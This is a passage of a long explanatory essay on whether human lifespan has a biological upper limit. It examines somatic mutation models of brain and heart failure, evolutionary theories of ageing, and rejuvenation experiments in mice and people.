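Liver cells die at half the rate of neurons, and people can survive with a fifth of them, so the liver would last about 1,300 years even if its cells never divided. In fact, surviving cells divide to replace those that die, and Efimov and colleagues assumed that each can do so about 90 times. Every division replaces one lost cell and leaves two cells that can each divide one fewer time, so replacing 0.124% of the liver's cells each year lowers the average number of divisions left by 0.00248 a year. At that rate, 90 divisions last about 36,000 years. The liver then lasts another 1,300 years without replacement, for a total close to the model's figure. When the model also included the liver's stem cells, no simulated liver failed within 100,000 years.

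Among dividing cells, a mutation that makes a cell divide faster can spread through a tissue. This calculation leaves out that problem because the model includes only the number of living cells, not their type.

### Combining the organs

A person in the model dies when any of the four organs fails, or from a background cause such as an accident. If these risks are independent, the chance of surviving to a given age is the product of the chances of escaping each one. By age 156, background causes would have killed about 6% of people, and almost no livers or lungs would have failed. If about 73% of brains and 73% of hearts were still working, the share of people alive would be 0.94 × 0.73 × 0.73, or about 50%. The combined median of 156 years is lower than the median for either the brain or the heart because some people's brains fail first and other people's hearts do.

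Organs in the same body probably do not fail independently. The median lifespan could be as high as 194 years if people with durable brains also had durable hearts, or as low as 146 if they tended to have fragile hearts. Under the same assumptions, the "maximum", the age that one person in 100,000 reaches, ranges from 210 to 557 years. Most people who lived that long would have started with unusually large organs or had cells that mutated unusually slowly.

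In a 2025 preprint, Efimov and colleagues estimated a median lifespan of 430 years without ageing and 134 to 170 years with mutations. The published version raised the first figure fourfold but the second by only 12 to 24 years. Background risks have little effect on the second figure because mutations would cause the brain and heart to fail within about two centuries anyway.

### Is it really an upper bound?

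Dmitrii Kriukov, one of the paper's authors, described the figures as a mathematical estimate and "not a verdict of inevitability". Some news reports still treated the result as a law of nature. ScienceAlert's *Even Perfect Anti-Aging Medicine Couldn't Make Humans Live Forever, Study Suggests* called it "a hard limit on the human lifespan", although it also quoted Kriukov's caveat.

Efimov and colleagues exclude organ transplants, large-scale cell replacement and any treatment that slows mutation, so their figure is a limit for people who receive none of these. They write that replacing neurons may be "our only viable path to 150+ year lifespans", although their median without it is 156 years.

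The figure might be wrong even for those people, because nobody has measured how often a mutation kills a neuron. The range of 146 to 194 years covers only the uncertainty about how organ failures are linked. The margin of error in the mutation counts alone means that neurons could be lost at 0.153% to 0.395% a year, so an average brain would fail after 129 to 334 years. The uncertainty about lethality is far larger. At the highest rate of loss that Efimov and colleagues considered plausible, the brain would fail after about 93 years. In their lowest case, where only mutations in one gene that every cell needs are lethal, it would last more than 100,000 years. Their main estimate is near the short end of this range, so a better estimate could be much longer.

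If people lost 0.244% of their neurons a year, they would lose 14% between the ages of 25 and 87. A study that counted neurons in 43 brains from people in that age range found no significant decline in the cortex. But the number of neurons varies so much from person to person that the study could easily have missed a loss of 14%.

The assumption that nothing replaces heart muscle cells is also doubtful. Efimov and colleagues cite evidence that the heart renews about 1% of these cells a year at age 20 and about 0.5% in old age. They leave this renewal out because it is far too slow to repair the damage from a heart attack. Yet even 0.5% is nearly twice the 0.261% that mutations would kill each year. If renewal continued at that pace, mutations might never kill enough cells to make the heart fail, and the brain alone would set the limit.

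The model omits other effects that would shorten lives. It includes only mutations that kill a cell outright, so a neuron that survives but works badly counts as healthy. It assumes that the immune system destroys cancers as reliably as it does in young adults. It also leaves out mutant clones, groups of cells that descend from one mutated cell and crowd out their neighbours. Such clones become common in the blood with age and are linked to heart disease.

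In BBC Science Focus' *We’ve found the true limit on how long humans can live*, João Pedro de Magalhães, who studies the biology of ageing at the University of Birmingham, calls any upper limit based on somatic mutations alone "highly speculative", because mutations are only one candidate cause of ageing. His criticism applies more to the headlines than to the paper, which deliberately isolates one cause. The team plans to add other causes next, according to *Researchers estimate the upper limit of human lifespan determined by somatic mutations* (2026), a summary from Skoltech, the Moscow institute where most of them work.

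De Magalhães's suggestion that reprogramming cells could let people live for 20,000 years is at least as speculative. For people to live that long on average, their yearly risk of death would have to be one in 20,000, which is lower than that of Swiss eight-year-olds. The figure is less extreme as a maximum, because if ageing stopped completely and everyone kept the risk of a Swiss 30-year-old, about one person in 2,600 would reach that age.

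The most secure result is that mutations threaten cells that nobody can replace far more than cells that replace themselves, whatever the true death rate of neurons.

### What replacing the neurons would take

The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Replacing 0.244% of them each year would take about 39 million new neurons, or 107,000 a day. Staying just above the 60% cut-off would take about 23 million a year. Making that many cells should not be the main difficulty, since bone marrow makes 39 million red blood cells in about 20 seconds.

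The difficulty is getting the new cells to work. A red blood cell can work anywhere in the bloodstream, but a neuron has to grow into the right place, connect to thousands of suitable cells and avoid disrupting existing circuits. The brain would also gradually become a different collection of cells. If 0.244% of neurons were replaced each year, half of the originals would remain after 284 years, and 9% after 1,000.

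Slowing mutation would avoid some of these problems. In the model, the time to failure is inversely proportional to the mutation rate, μ, so halving μ would double the brain's lifespan to about 400 years. A tenfold cut would extend it to about 2,000 years, by which time background causes would have killed more than half of the population.

### Mutation rates in other mammals

Evolution has produced mammals with very different mutation rates. Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2022), in *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals*, compared 16 species, from mice to giraffes. They sequenced DNA from 208 intestinal crypts, tiny pits in the gut lining. All the cells in a crypt descend from one recent stem cell and share its mutations, so researchers can detect those mutations by sequencing the cells together rather than individually.

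Human crypts gained about 47 single-letter changes a year and mouse crypts gained 796. Cells mutated more slowly in longer-lived species, and lifespan explained 82% of the variation in mutation rate between species. Body size mattered much less. Giraffes weigh about 23,000 times as much as naked mole-rats, but both live for about 25 years, and their cells gain 99 and 93 mutations a year respectively. Because long-lived species mutate slowly, the number of mutations per cell at the end of life varied only threefold, from about 1,800 to 5,400, even though lifespan varied 30-fold.

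We would expect this pattern if mutations contributed to ageing, but it does not prove that they do. Long-lived species may have evolved better protection against every kind of damage. Cagan and colleagues note that telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, also shorten more slowly in longer-lived species.

People born with faulty DNA-copying enzymes provide a more direct test. In 2021 Philip Robinson and colleagues at the Wellcome Sanger Institute reported that these people have far more mutations than usual in their healthy tissues. These people also have a high risk of cancer, but they show no obvious signs of early ageing. This is strong evidence against the idea that mutations cause all of ageing by making cells everywhere malfunction. It is weaker evidence about the brain, because these enzymes act mainly when cells divide, and neurons don't divide.

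Mouse and human cells run at almost the same temperature and use much the same chemistry, but mouse cells gain mutations 17 times as fast. Physics therefore does not require a rate anywhere near that of mice, and it may not require the human rate either. Efimov and colleagues point out that bowhead whales gain mutations unusually slowly, perhaps because their cells make about 100 times as much of a protein that helps to repair broken DNA. No one knows whether doctors could safely slow mutation in an adult human brain.

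### The original genome is still readable

Efimov and colleagues describe somatic mutations as "pure information loss". That is true of a single cell, but the body as a whole still has the information, because most mutations differ from one cell to the next. A DNA letter that has changed in one neuron is still correct in nearly all the others.

By their paper's estimates, a neuron in an 80-year-old has about 1,470 single-letter changes among its 6.2 billion letters of DNA, or one in 4.2 million. Suppose someone reads the DNA of three unrelated cells from that person perfectly and accepts the majority version of each letter, as in von Neumann's machines. The majority can be wrong only where two cells have changed at the same position, and the expected number of such positions in the whole genome is about 0.001. Three cells would therefore almost always be enough to recover the genome that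 person started with.

Real sequencing is less accurate, because copying a single cell's DNA before reading it introduces errors that look like mutations, so researchers need more cells. The cells should also come from different tissues, because mutations from the first days of an embryo's life can be present in a large share of the body, and a mutant clone can take over much of the blood. Researchers already compare tissues routinely. Cagan and colleagues found the mutations in each gut crypt by comparing its DNA with that of skin, muscle or other tissue from the same animal. A young person could also have their genome sequenced now and keep the file of about 1.5 gigabytes.

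Even when the correct sequence is known, it still has to be restored in the cells. Every neuron has its own errors, so each would need different corrections, for a total of about 24 trillion edits across the cortex. Present methods of reading a cell's entire genome destroy the cell, and present gene editors target the same sequence, or the same few, in every cell they reach. An editor would also have to make fewer mistakes than it fixed. These are severe engineering problems, but they don't require recovering information that no longer exists anywhere. Efimov and colleagues themselves list whole-genome editing among possible future treatments, though they call such approaches "extremely far from clinical application".

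Growing new cells avoids most of this work. A laboratory could check one cell against the original genome, multiply it and test its descendants for new mutations. In the liver or the blood, replacing cells this way could make correcting them unnecessary.

### The brain's wiring has no second copy

A new neuron with a perfect genome would not restore the memories that the old one helped to store. Memories depend on which neurons connect to each other and how strongly. Those connections form through experience, so the genome contains no record of them, and another person's brain could not supply them because each person's experience is different. Once a neuron and its connections are lost, the body has no copy to rebuild them from.

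This loss is closer to what "entropic" implies. Even a superintelligence could not work out the missing connections if nothing left in the brain or in outside records contained information about them. It might infer some of them, because the brain spreads many memories over large numbers of neurons. People lose some neurons over a lifetime without losing a memory each time.

The speed of replacement therefore matters. If new neurons were added gradually, the surrounding circuits might shape them to take over the roles of the old cells before too many of those cells had died. Similarly, neurons already replace most of the proteins in their connections within weeks, while the connections themselves can last for years. Nobody has shown that a human memory can survive the replacement of the cells that hold it. Treatment would also have to begin early, because it could preserve only the memories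 that were still there.

### Ageing as a loss of information

Cells also carry information about how to use their genes. Epigenetic marks are chemical changes to DNA and the proteins around it that help switch genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence. They help a neuron and a liver cell with the same genome behave differently. StudyFinds' *Is anti aging science misguided* (2025) compares mutations to tears and stains in a book and epigenetic changes to a piano going out of tune.

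David Sinclair, a geneticist at Harvard Medical School, argues that mammals age mainly because their epigenetic marks become disordered, and that cells keep enough information to restore them. In 2023 he and his colleagues tested this in mice whose DNA they could cut at about 20 places. The cells repaired the cuts with few mutations, but the mice later became frail and grey, and their epigenetic marks resembled those of older animals. Critics, including the biochemist Charles Brenner, replied that cutting DNA can also make cells stop dividing or die, so the experiment did not show that disordered marks caused the frailty and greying.

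De Magalhães also calls ageing "an information problem rather than wear and tear", but he suspects the cause is the way cells are programmed, which keeps them following instructions that have become harmful. Wagner notes in *Why we age* that biologists have argued for more than a century about whether ageing comes from accumulated errors or from processes related to development. A treatment would have to restore lost settings if Sinclair is right, or change a program that is still running if de Magalhães is. Under either theory, ageing would be more reversible than if mutations did most of the harm.

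Much of the evidence comes from epigenetic clocks, formulas that estimate a person's age from methylation, a common type of epigenetic mark. These clocks could be accurate even if the body follows no timetable, because random changes can accumulate at a predictable rate. Suppose each of 1,000 marks has a 0.5% chance of disappearing every year. By age 40, about 180 will have gone, give or take 12, and about four more will disappear each year. Counting the missing marks would therefore usually give a person's age to within about three years. *Aging clocks based on accumulating stochastic variation* concludes from similar reasoning that an accurate clock does not require a programmed process.

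Researchers often describe this disorder as entropy, in the sense that Claude Shannon gave the word in his theory of information. If a fraction *p* of cells carry a mark at some site, the entropy of that site is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy of a methylation site is zero when all cells agree and peaks at one bit when half of them carry the mark. If the share of cells carrying the mark falls from 95% to 80%, entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.72 bits. Chan, Rubbi and Pellegrini (2025), in *DNA methylation entropy is a biomarker for aging*, measured methylation in cells from cheek swabs and found that entropy predicted people's ages about as accurately as ordinary methylation clocks do. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The entropic view of aging*, extend the idea to the whole body with a tentative model in which the body builds order during development, maintains it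 in adulthood and loses it in old age.

Shannon entropy differs from the entropy in the second law of thermodynamics, although their formulas are related. *How can aging be reversed* describes the link between them as an analogy. *Epigenetic Clocks* argues that reversing the rise in entropy is feasible because the body is an open system. That does make reversal possible, but taking in food and losing heat don't provide the information about which epigenetic marks a cell should restore.

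In a 2024 paper on ageing clocks and entropy, Andrei Tarkhov, Kirill Denisov and Peter Fedichev argued that age reversal would be very hard because much of the change in DNA methylation with age comes from a huge number of small, independent random events. Undoing them one at a time would require control over an enormous number of sites, so slowing their accumulation may be more realistic. This argument is strongest if each error needs its own correction. If a cell still holds a guide to the right pattern, a single process could correct millions of random errors without identifying each one beforehand.

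Reprogramming suggests that cells keep such a guide to at least some of the pattern. When researchers switch on certain genes in adult cells, clocks, including the one made from random variation, give the cells a younger age. But a younger reading does not prove that a cell works better. The same paper warns that clocks may rely on sites that cells maintain poorly because those sites matter little. According to Skoltech's *Study challenges results of biological age tests, suggests tweak for ‘aging clocks’* (2024), existing clocks are inadequate for judging reprogramming, partly because they do not report how uncertain their estimates are.

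Mutations may also cause some of the epigenetic disorder. Trey Ideker and colleagues at the University of California San Diego found that changes in methylation tend to occur near mutations, according to StudyFinds. If mutations cause those changes, resetting the marks would leave the underlying mutations in place. However, reprogramming lowers a cell's clock reading without correcting its mutations, so the clock's signal can't depend entirely on them.

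### Damage that the body cannot regulate

Strengthening the body's own repair systems can fix only the damage they can detect and act on. *A Control-Theoretic Model of Damage Accumulation and Boundedness in Biological Aging* (Barkman, 2026) therefore divides damage into part *A*, which the body can regulate, and part *B*, which only engineering could remove. Damage belongs in *B* if it has almost no effect on the signals that guide repair, or if stronger signals would not reduce it. The paper's examples include mutant clones, faulty DNA in mitochondria and permanent cell loss.

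Each kind of damage appears at a constant rate, α or β, and disappears in proportion to how much is present:

d*A*/d*t* = α − *R*_A *A*

d*B*/d*t* = β − *R*_B *B*

*R*_A is the body's own rate of removal, and *R*_B is the rate that engineers provide. Without engineering, *R*_B is zero and *B* grows forever, however strong natural repair becomes. This follows from how Barkman defines *B*, so the model can't show how much damage of that kind people have.

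According to his theorem, total damage stays bounded if *R*_A is at least α and *R*_B is at least β. These conditions are stricter than the equations require, because *B* settles at β/*R*_B with any constant removal rate above zero. If one unit of damage appears each year and engineers remove 1% of the total annually, the total levels off at 100 units. But bounded damage can still be fatal. If a person dies at 60 units, engineers would have to remove more than 1.7% a year.

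Barkman also ran the model with 3,000 combinations of settings. The production rate of *B* had by far the strongest link to the long-term rate of ageing, with a rank correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.08 for the maximum strength of natural repair. These results reflect his equations and the ranges he chose, because he did not fit the model to measurements from people or animals. They still illustrate how a treatment could improve health for years without stopping ageing.

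In the model, treatments for *A* include exercise, rapamycin and partial reprogramming, and treatments for *B* include gene correction and cell replacement. Barkman recommends starting with *B*. Stronger repair can also make cells divide more, including cells already on the way to becoming cancers, so doctors would need to find and remove dangerous clones before trying to make the rest of the body younger.

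## Evolved limits on repair, and what rejuvenation experiments have shown

Bodies leave some damage unrepaired because lasting repair did little to help their ancestors reproduce. In the wild, predators, cold, hunger and infection kill most animals before they can grow old. A harmful gene that acts only late in life therefore harms few animals, and natural selection does little to remove it. The British biologist Peter Medawar set out this argument in 1952, and most evolutionary theories of ageing still build on it.

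### Why natural selection allows ageing

Suppose mice did not age, bred at a steady rate all their lives and had a 75% chance of dying each year from external causes. Only 1.6% would live to the age of three, so a mutation that killed every carrier on its third birthday would reduce carriers' average number of offspring by 1.6%. In a safer species, where 10% died each year, 73% would live to three and the same mutation would reduce that number by 73%.

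In 1957 the American biologist George Williams pointed out that selection can even favour such a mutation if it also does some good early in life. If carriers among the mice also bred 5% faster from the start, they would leave about 3% more offspring than other mice, and the mutation would spread even though it kills every carrier that reaches the age of three. In the safer species, carriers with the same advantage would still leave about 70% fewer offspring than non-carriers. Biologists call this trade-off antagonistic pleiotropy. Genetic evidence for it was lacking in 1957, but Austad and Hoffman (2018) conclude in *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* that such trade-offs are common and perhaps universal.

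The "disposable soma" theory, which Thomas Kirkwood proposed in 1977, applies similar reasoning to how animals use food. An animal has to divide a limited supply of energy between breeding and maintaining its soma, which is the whole body apart from eggs and sperm. A mouse gains little from a body that could last 20 years if an owl will probably eat it within a year. Whales have few predators, so they gain more from maintenance. Flight gives birds and bats a similar advantage over other animals of their size. Hydra and many plants hardly separate the soma from the germ line, because they keep stem cells that can form every type of cell. *Asymmetry, division of labour and the evolution of ageing in multicellular organisms* suggests that this helps to explain why they seem to age so slowly.

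According to *Horizons in the evolution of aging* (Flatt and Partridge, 2018), these theories had a secure experimental basis by the 1980s. In one of the best-known experiments, Michael Rose bred fruit flies only from eggs that older flies had laid. After about 15 generations, the flies lived longer than ordinary ones but laid fewer eggs when young. Steven Austad later found that opossums on an island with few predators aged more slowly than those on the nearby mainland.

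A minority of researchers think that selection favoured ageing for its own sake. Mitteldorf (2017) argues in *In the press this week* that some of the mechanisms behind human ageing are so ancient that they must have a purpose. If so, it might be possible to switch ageing off, as Elon Musk hopes. The usual objection is that replacing old animals with young ones would bring no benefit unless the old ones had already declined.

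### What evolution's record means for engineers

Selection weakens with age for every organ, so Williams expected them all to deteriorate together, leaving no single cause for doctors to remove. He therefore placed the "fountain of youth" in "the limbo of scientific impossibilities", along with perpetual motion (quoted in Mitteldorf, 2021, *Is aging inevitable?*). The comparison with perpetual motion is too strong, because his argument implies only that ending ageing would take many repairs.

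Single genes also mattered more than he expected. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon and colleagues doubled the lifespan of roundworms by weakening one gene, *daf-2*. When Gordon Lithgow's group later mixed similar mutants with ordinary worms, the mutants almost disappeared within about four generations. Natural selection worked against them because they reproduced less when young, which would hardly matter to a 60-year-old patient.

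Engineers also have more food to work with than wild animals do, and they can use parts from outside the body. Evolution never produced a way to renew the proteins in a human lens, but surgeons routinely replace the clouded lens of an old eye with a plastic one, without changing any of the genes that let it cloud over.

In *Will we ever achieve immortality?*, Ramakrishnan (2026) makes a prominent sceptical case. He argues that evolutionary compromises have left each species with a maximum natural lifespan. He thinks people are unlikely to live much beyond Jeanne Calment's 122 years under present biological constraints, and that going further "would require altering the biology of aging itself".

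He told 80,000 Hours that no physical or chemical law prevents people from living past 110, since some whales and sharks live for centuries. He also told Prospect that eternal life is "a scientific possibility", though the magazine reported it as being as unlikely as ever. He would not be surprised if many more people lived into their 90s, but he thinks doubling the human lifespan would require major breakthroughs. His position therefore counts strongly against Ray Kurzweil's dates, but only weakly against the claim that ageing could ever be ended.

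Evolutionary theory doesn't predict a fixed age at which everyone must die, either. Weak selection at late ages explains why the hazard rate rises, but gives no reason for it to reach 100% at any particular age. Scientific American reports that some geneticists believe evolution has set a hard limit of around 115 years, but Calment lived seven years past that age.

A better evolutionary argument against engineering is that ageing may be too complicated to repair. If selection has acted only weakly on old age across the genome, thousands of genes could do harm late in life, and a bowhead whale's long life may depend on very many small genetic differences. Copying them all into a living adult looks hopeless. Lens surgery suggests a way around this, because it removes the damage without correcting every gene that contributed to it. But a lens is a simple part that works almost on its own, whereas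 in tissues that renew themselves, solving one problem can make another worse.

### Failing cells and cancerous cells

*Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging* (Nelson and Masel, 2017) argues that one such trade-off makes ageing unavoidable. In its model, every cell has two qualities, vigour (how well it functions) and cooperation (how much it does for the body even when this puts the cell at a disadvantage, for example by not dividing when it shouldn't). Damage lowers both over time. If cells compete to survive and divide, vigorous cells replace feeble ones, but competition also favours uncooperative cells, some of them cancerous. If cells don't compete, cancers spread less but feeble cells accumulate.

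In a tissue of constant size, the changes in average vigour *v* and average cooperation *c* over a short time are

change in *v* = α × cov(*v*, *f*)/*F* − damage to *v*

change in *c* = α × cov(*c*, *f*)/*F* − damage to *c*

where α is the share of cells that compete, *f* is a cell's competitive ability and *F* is the average of *f*. The covariance, cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high in the same cells. Vigorous cells compete well, so competition can offset the damage to vigour. Cooperative cells compete badly, so competition adds to the loss of cooperation. With no competition, α is zero and both averages fall.

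Nelson and Masel illustrated this with a simulation in which 0.1% of cells lost their vigour at each step and 0.001% became cancerous. Without competition between cells, half of them would have stopped working properly after about 690 steps. A small amount of competition removed many of the feeble cells and kept the tissue working for longer, until cancerous cells took over. Making cells tougher, so that each failure required two mutations instead of one, delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

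In publicity for the paper, which Fight Aging! reprinted under the title *Theorizing that Aging is an Emergent Property of Cellular Competition*, the researchers said that stopping ageing "can't be done by natural selection or by anything else". The paper is more careful, stating that the model concerns only whether decline happens, not how fast, and that the body's defences might slow ageing "perhaps even to negligible rates". The theorem would hold even if the decline took 50,000 years to become noticeable.

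Mitteldorf, who also co-wrote a letter of objection to the journal, made the same point about speed. He replied that a model can prove that something is possible but never that it is impossible, because nature may not follow the model's assumptions. He cited Pando, a grove of genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that he says is 80,000 years old. Pando is weak evidence about human ageing, because its trunks die and are replaced by new ones, and rigid plant tissue stops cancerous cells from spreading. But it does show that a multicellular organism can last an extremely long time.

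Kang Hao Cheong and colleagues offered a different reply in 2018, based on Parrondo's paradox, in which a player can win by alternating between two losing games. In a later model, described in *Extending the Lifespan of Multicellular Organisms via Periodic and Stochastic Intercellular Competition*, cells could delay cancer and lengthen the organism's life by alternating between competition and cooperation. Nelson and Masel rejected the 2018 argument in *Unicellular survival precludes Parrondo's paradox*. In their model, a pause in competition stops cancerous cells from becoming more common but does not make them rarer, so alternating can only slow the decline.

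The advocacy group Lifespan.io objects in *Is Immortality Possible or Is Aging Inevitable?* that Nelson and Masel's model describes what evolution can do and leaves out medicine. This is the most important objection, and one of the model's assumptions supports it. Nelson and Masel write that competition between cells could keep a tissue healthy if undamaged cells kept arriving, but they dismiss this as a permanent solution because the body's stem cells also degrade. But doctors could supply new cells from outside the body after checking their DNA.

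Doctors can also select cells by traits other than how fast they grow. If cancerous cells doubled in number every year, a treatment that killed 99.9% of them every ten years would keep their number roughly constant. Real cancers often evolve resistance, so doctors would need to keep finding new treatments, which is hard, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

### The argument from slower recovery

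Another proposed limit comes from how slowly old people recover from disturbances. Pyrkov, Avchaciov and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal analysis of blood markers reveals progressive loss of resilience*, estimated that people would lose all ability to recover between the ages of 120 and 150. They called this a "fundamental or absolute limit of human lifespan".

The researchers began with routine blood counts from an American health survey of about 73,000 people. They used the deaths among participants aged 40 and over to build a formula that converts a blood count into a single score for the risk of death. They then applied it to 1,082 customers of a Russian testing company, each of whom had taken 10 to 20 blood tests within about three and a half years. For the main analysis, they kept the 407 people aged 40 to 90 whose scores did not suggest frailty.

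A person's score goes up and down with infections, stress and other disturbances, then drifts back towards its usual level. The correlation between today's deviation and the deviation after a time *t* falls as

*C*(*t*) = e^(−ε*t*)

where ε is the recovery rate and 1/ε is the typical recovery time. Recovery took about two weeks at around 40 and more than eight weeks at around 90. The rate fell with age in roughly a straight line, and extending the line gave an age at which it would reach zero. Someone of that age would never fully recover from even a minor disturbance. Scores also varied more among older people, as the model predicts, and extending that trend gave 120 to 150 years. Daily step counts from more than 4,500 wearers of fitness bands showed a similar pattern.

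The decline up to 90 is well supported, but the limit depends on extending it for decades beyond the data. Simple calculations from the paper's rounded figures show that the limit changes greatly with the recovery times and the shape of decline assumed. If recovery took three weeks at 40 and six weeks at 90, a straight line for the recovery rate would reach zero at 140. With two weeks and eight weeks, it would reach zero at about 107, but Calment lived 15 years longer than that. If the rate instead started at the three-week level at 40 and halved every 50 years, recovery would take 12 weeks at 140 and the rate would never reach zero.

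The study also compared different people at different ages, because it followed nobody for more than a few years. *Deep longitudinal phenotyping of wearable sensor data reveals independent markers of longevity* found the same roughly linear decline in step counts, but it is a companion to the original study and involves the same extrapolation.

Treatment can change recovery rates. *Measurements of damage and repair of binary health attributes* tracked when health problems appeared and disappeared in mice and people. In mice, exercise and the blood-pressure drug enalapril changed the rates of both damage and repair. The study also found that the faster onset of new problems contributes more to decline in old age than slower recovery does, which suggests that recovery time explains only part of that decline.

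Pyrkov and colleagues argue that curing individual diseases would not raise the maximum lifespan much, and that treatments would have to act on ageing itself. They add, "We do not foresee any laws of nature prohibiting such an intervention." Headlines about an absolute limit tend to leave this out. Their estimate of 120 to 150 years is therefore a forecast for people whose ageing has not been treated.

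### Drugs that lengthen the lives of mice

Researchers have treated ageing in mice with some success, but they disagree about what counts as success. Gladyshev, Anderson and colleagues surveyed specialists for *Disagreement on foundational principles of biological aging* (2024) and found that no definition of ageing or rejuvenation had majority support. A treatment can lengthen life, slow the loss of function and the rise in the risk of death, or return some marker, such as an epigenetic clock, to a younger value. Any of these can happen without the others.

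Rapamycin clearly lengthens life in mice. In 2009 David Harrison and colleagues reported a trial in genetically varied mice at three laboratories. Treatment began when the mice were 600 days old, roughly equivalent to age 60 in a person. The age by which 90% had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. Later trials with higher doses produced larger gains, raising median lifespan by up to about a quarter.

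Even living a quarter longer doesn't prove that a mouse ages more slowly. Laboratory mice live about 900 days, and their risk of death doubles roughly every 100 days. Cutting that risk by three-quarters at every age would therefore add about 200 days, or 22%, without slowing the doubling. In people, the same cut would add 16 years.

Measurements of the animals' bodies are also ambiguous. In 2013 Frauke Neff and colleagues measured more than 150 traits in mice on rapamycin and found that most of those that change with age did not improve. Many of those that did improve changed by a similar amount in young mice, which suggests that the drug affected them directly rather than slowing their decline. Other researchers have found benefits in the heart, the immune system and elsewhere, so rapamycin may slow some parts of ageing but not others.

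Combining drugs has produced larger gains. In the Max Planck experiment, rapamycin alone lengthened the lives of mice by about 15–20%, trametinib alone by 5–10%, and the two together by about 30%. Mice given both drugs also stayed healthier for longer, with fewer tumours and less inflammation in the brain. But most laboratory mice die of cancer and trametinib is a cancer drug, so part of the gain probably comes from preventing one disease. Acarbose, a diabetes drug, seems to add to rapamycin's effect in male mice but not in females.

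### Partial reprogramming

Evolution did produce one form of rejuvenation. As the Weizmann Institute's *Extending maximal human lifespan* points out, a 40-year-old egg and a 40-year-old sperm combine to make a baby of age zero. Eggs, sperm and early embryos erase most of the epigenetic changes that come with age. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi showed that four genes could cause a similar reset in ordinary mouse cells. The reset also erases a cell's type, which would be fatal in a working heart. Partial reprogramming switches on some or all of these genes briefly, so that cells become younger in some respects without losing their type.

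In 2016, researchers at the Salk Institute in California ran the experiment that made the idea famous. They used mice with a version of progeria, a genetic disease that resembles rapid ageing. Such mice normally die at about seven months, compared with about two years for typical laboratory mice (Reynolds, 2026, *Inside the scientific quest to reverse human aging*). The researchers switched on the four genes for two days a week, and the mice lived roughly 30% longer, though their disease differs from normal ageing.

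Results in normal mice are more modest. In 2022 a team including several of the same researchers reported that months of treatment gave the skin and kidneys of ageing mice younger epigenetic marks, and that their skin healed better. The experiment did not test whether the mice lived longer.

Rejuvenate Bio, an American company, did test lifespan, using a virus to deliver three of the genes to mice that were already 124 weeks old. The treated mice lived for a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with about nine for untreated mice, which the company described as a 109% increase in remaining lifespan. Measured from birth, median lifespan rose 7%, from about 133 weeks to 142.5. The experiment was small and other laboratories need to repeat it, but it is direct evidence that reprogramming can lengthen life even when it starts late.

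In 2020, David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard reported that the same three genes helped damaged optic nerves regrow in mice and restored some of the vision that mice had lost to old age or a condition like glaucoma. The researchers left out the fourth gene, *c-Myc*, because it promotes cancer.

Cancer remains one of the main dangers. The Washington Post's *Inside the scientific quest to reverse human ageing using DNA* reports that some animal experiments caused tumours and deaths. A cell that is rejuvenated too far loses its identity and may form a tumour containing several kinds of tissue. The right dose for one organ may be lethal in another, so treating the whole body would be much harder than injecting the eye.

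Human trials have started with the eye. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) reports that in April 2026, a doctor in Glendale, California, injected a treatment called ER-100 into the left eye of a man in his early 70s with advanced glaucoma. Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, developed ER-100. The treatment carries the three genes and a switch that the patient controls by taking the antibiotic doxycycline. This early trial mainly tests safety and also includes people who have lost vision after a kind of stroke in the optic nerve.

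If patients in the trial regained some sight, it would show that partial reprogramming can restore a lost function in a person. But the trial is small and treats only the eye, so it cannot show whether reprogramming slows ageing or lengthens life.

### Replacing old tissue

Researchers can replace old cells with young ones instead of making the old ones younger. In 2003 Shelley Cargill and colleagues transplanted young ovaries into 11-month-old mice whose own ovaries they had removed early in life. These mice had a remaining life expectancy 40% longer than that of ordinary mice of the same age. The new ovaries lengthened life, perhaps through the hormones they produced, but nobody showed that they slowed ageing in the rest of the body.

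Young blood has produced smaller gains. In an experiment published in 2023, researchers joined the circulations of old and young mice for three months and then separated them. The old mice lived about 10% longer than old mice joined to other old mice, and their tissues measured younger on epigenetic clocks. Transfusions have been less effective in people. In an early trial described in Mitteldorf's 2017 post, plasma from young donors did not change the mental decline of Alzheimer's patients.

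Brain tissue is the hardest to replace, but transplanted neurons can connect to an adult brain. In 2016 scientists in Munich killed some neurons in the visual cortex of adult mice and transplanted neurons from mouse embryos. Over the following weeks, the new cells formed connections with the appropriate parts of the brain and began to respond to particular visual patterns, much as the original cells had. The experiment repaired a small injury, but it didn't test whether an old brain could keep its memories while more and more of its cells were replaced, or whether the animal would live longer.

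Doctors have also transplanted neurons into people with Parkinson's disease, who lose cells that produce dopamine. In a trial reported in 2025, 12 patients received dopamine-producing cells grown from embryonic stem cells. Brain scans suggested that the cells survived for at least 18 months, and some patients moved better, but the trial had no comparison group. These transplants replace a source of dopamine rather than the detailed wiring that stores memories.

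### Results in people so far

No trial has shown that a treatment slows the rise in a person's risk of death. Some drugs have improved functions that decline with age. In 2014 Joan Mannick and colleagues reported that everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, improved older people's response to flu vaccine by about 20%. A related drug failed in a large trial in 2019 because it did not reduce respiratory illness.

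The PEARL trial gave healthy adults a placebo or one of two small weekly doses of rapamycin for 48 weeks. The drug did not reduce the fat around their organs, which was the main outcome. Women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain. About 115 people took part, too few to show whether the drug affects survival.

The best evidence that a treatment may slow a marker of human ageing comes from the American CALERIE trial, in which healthy adults cut their calories by about 12% on average for two years. A clock designed to measure the current pace of ageing ran 2–3% slower in them than in the comparison group, but two other clocks showed no effect. If ageing itself slowed by 3% from the age of 40, a person who would have died at 80 would gain about a year.

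Gregory Fahy and colleagues reported an apparent reversal of epigenetic ageing in 2019. Nine men took growth hormone and two other drugs for a year, and their average age on an epigenetic clock was about 1.5 years lower at the end than at the start. The study had no control group, and nobody knows whether lowering a person's clock reading makes them live longer.

### Why gains may shrink in humans

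Large gains in short-lived animals have tended to become smaller in longer-lived ones. The clearest comparison involves genes that control growth in response to food. Weakening related signals has these effects:

| Species | Genetic change | Effect on lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Weakened *daf-2* | About double |
| Fruit fly | Loss of *chico* | Up to about 50% longer |
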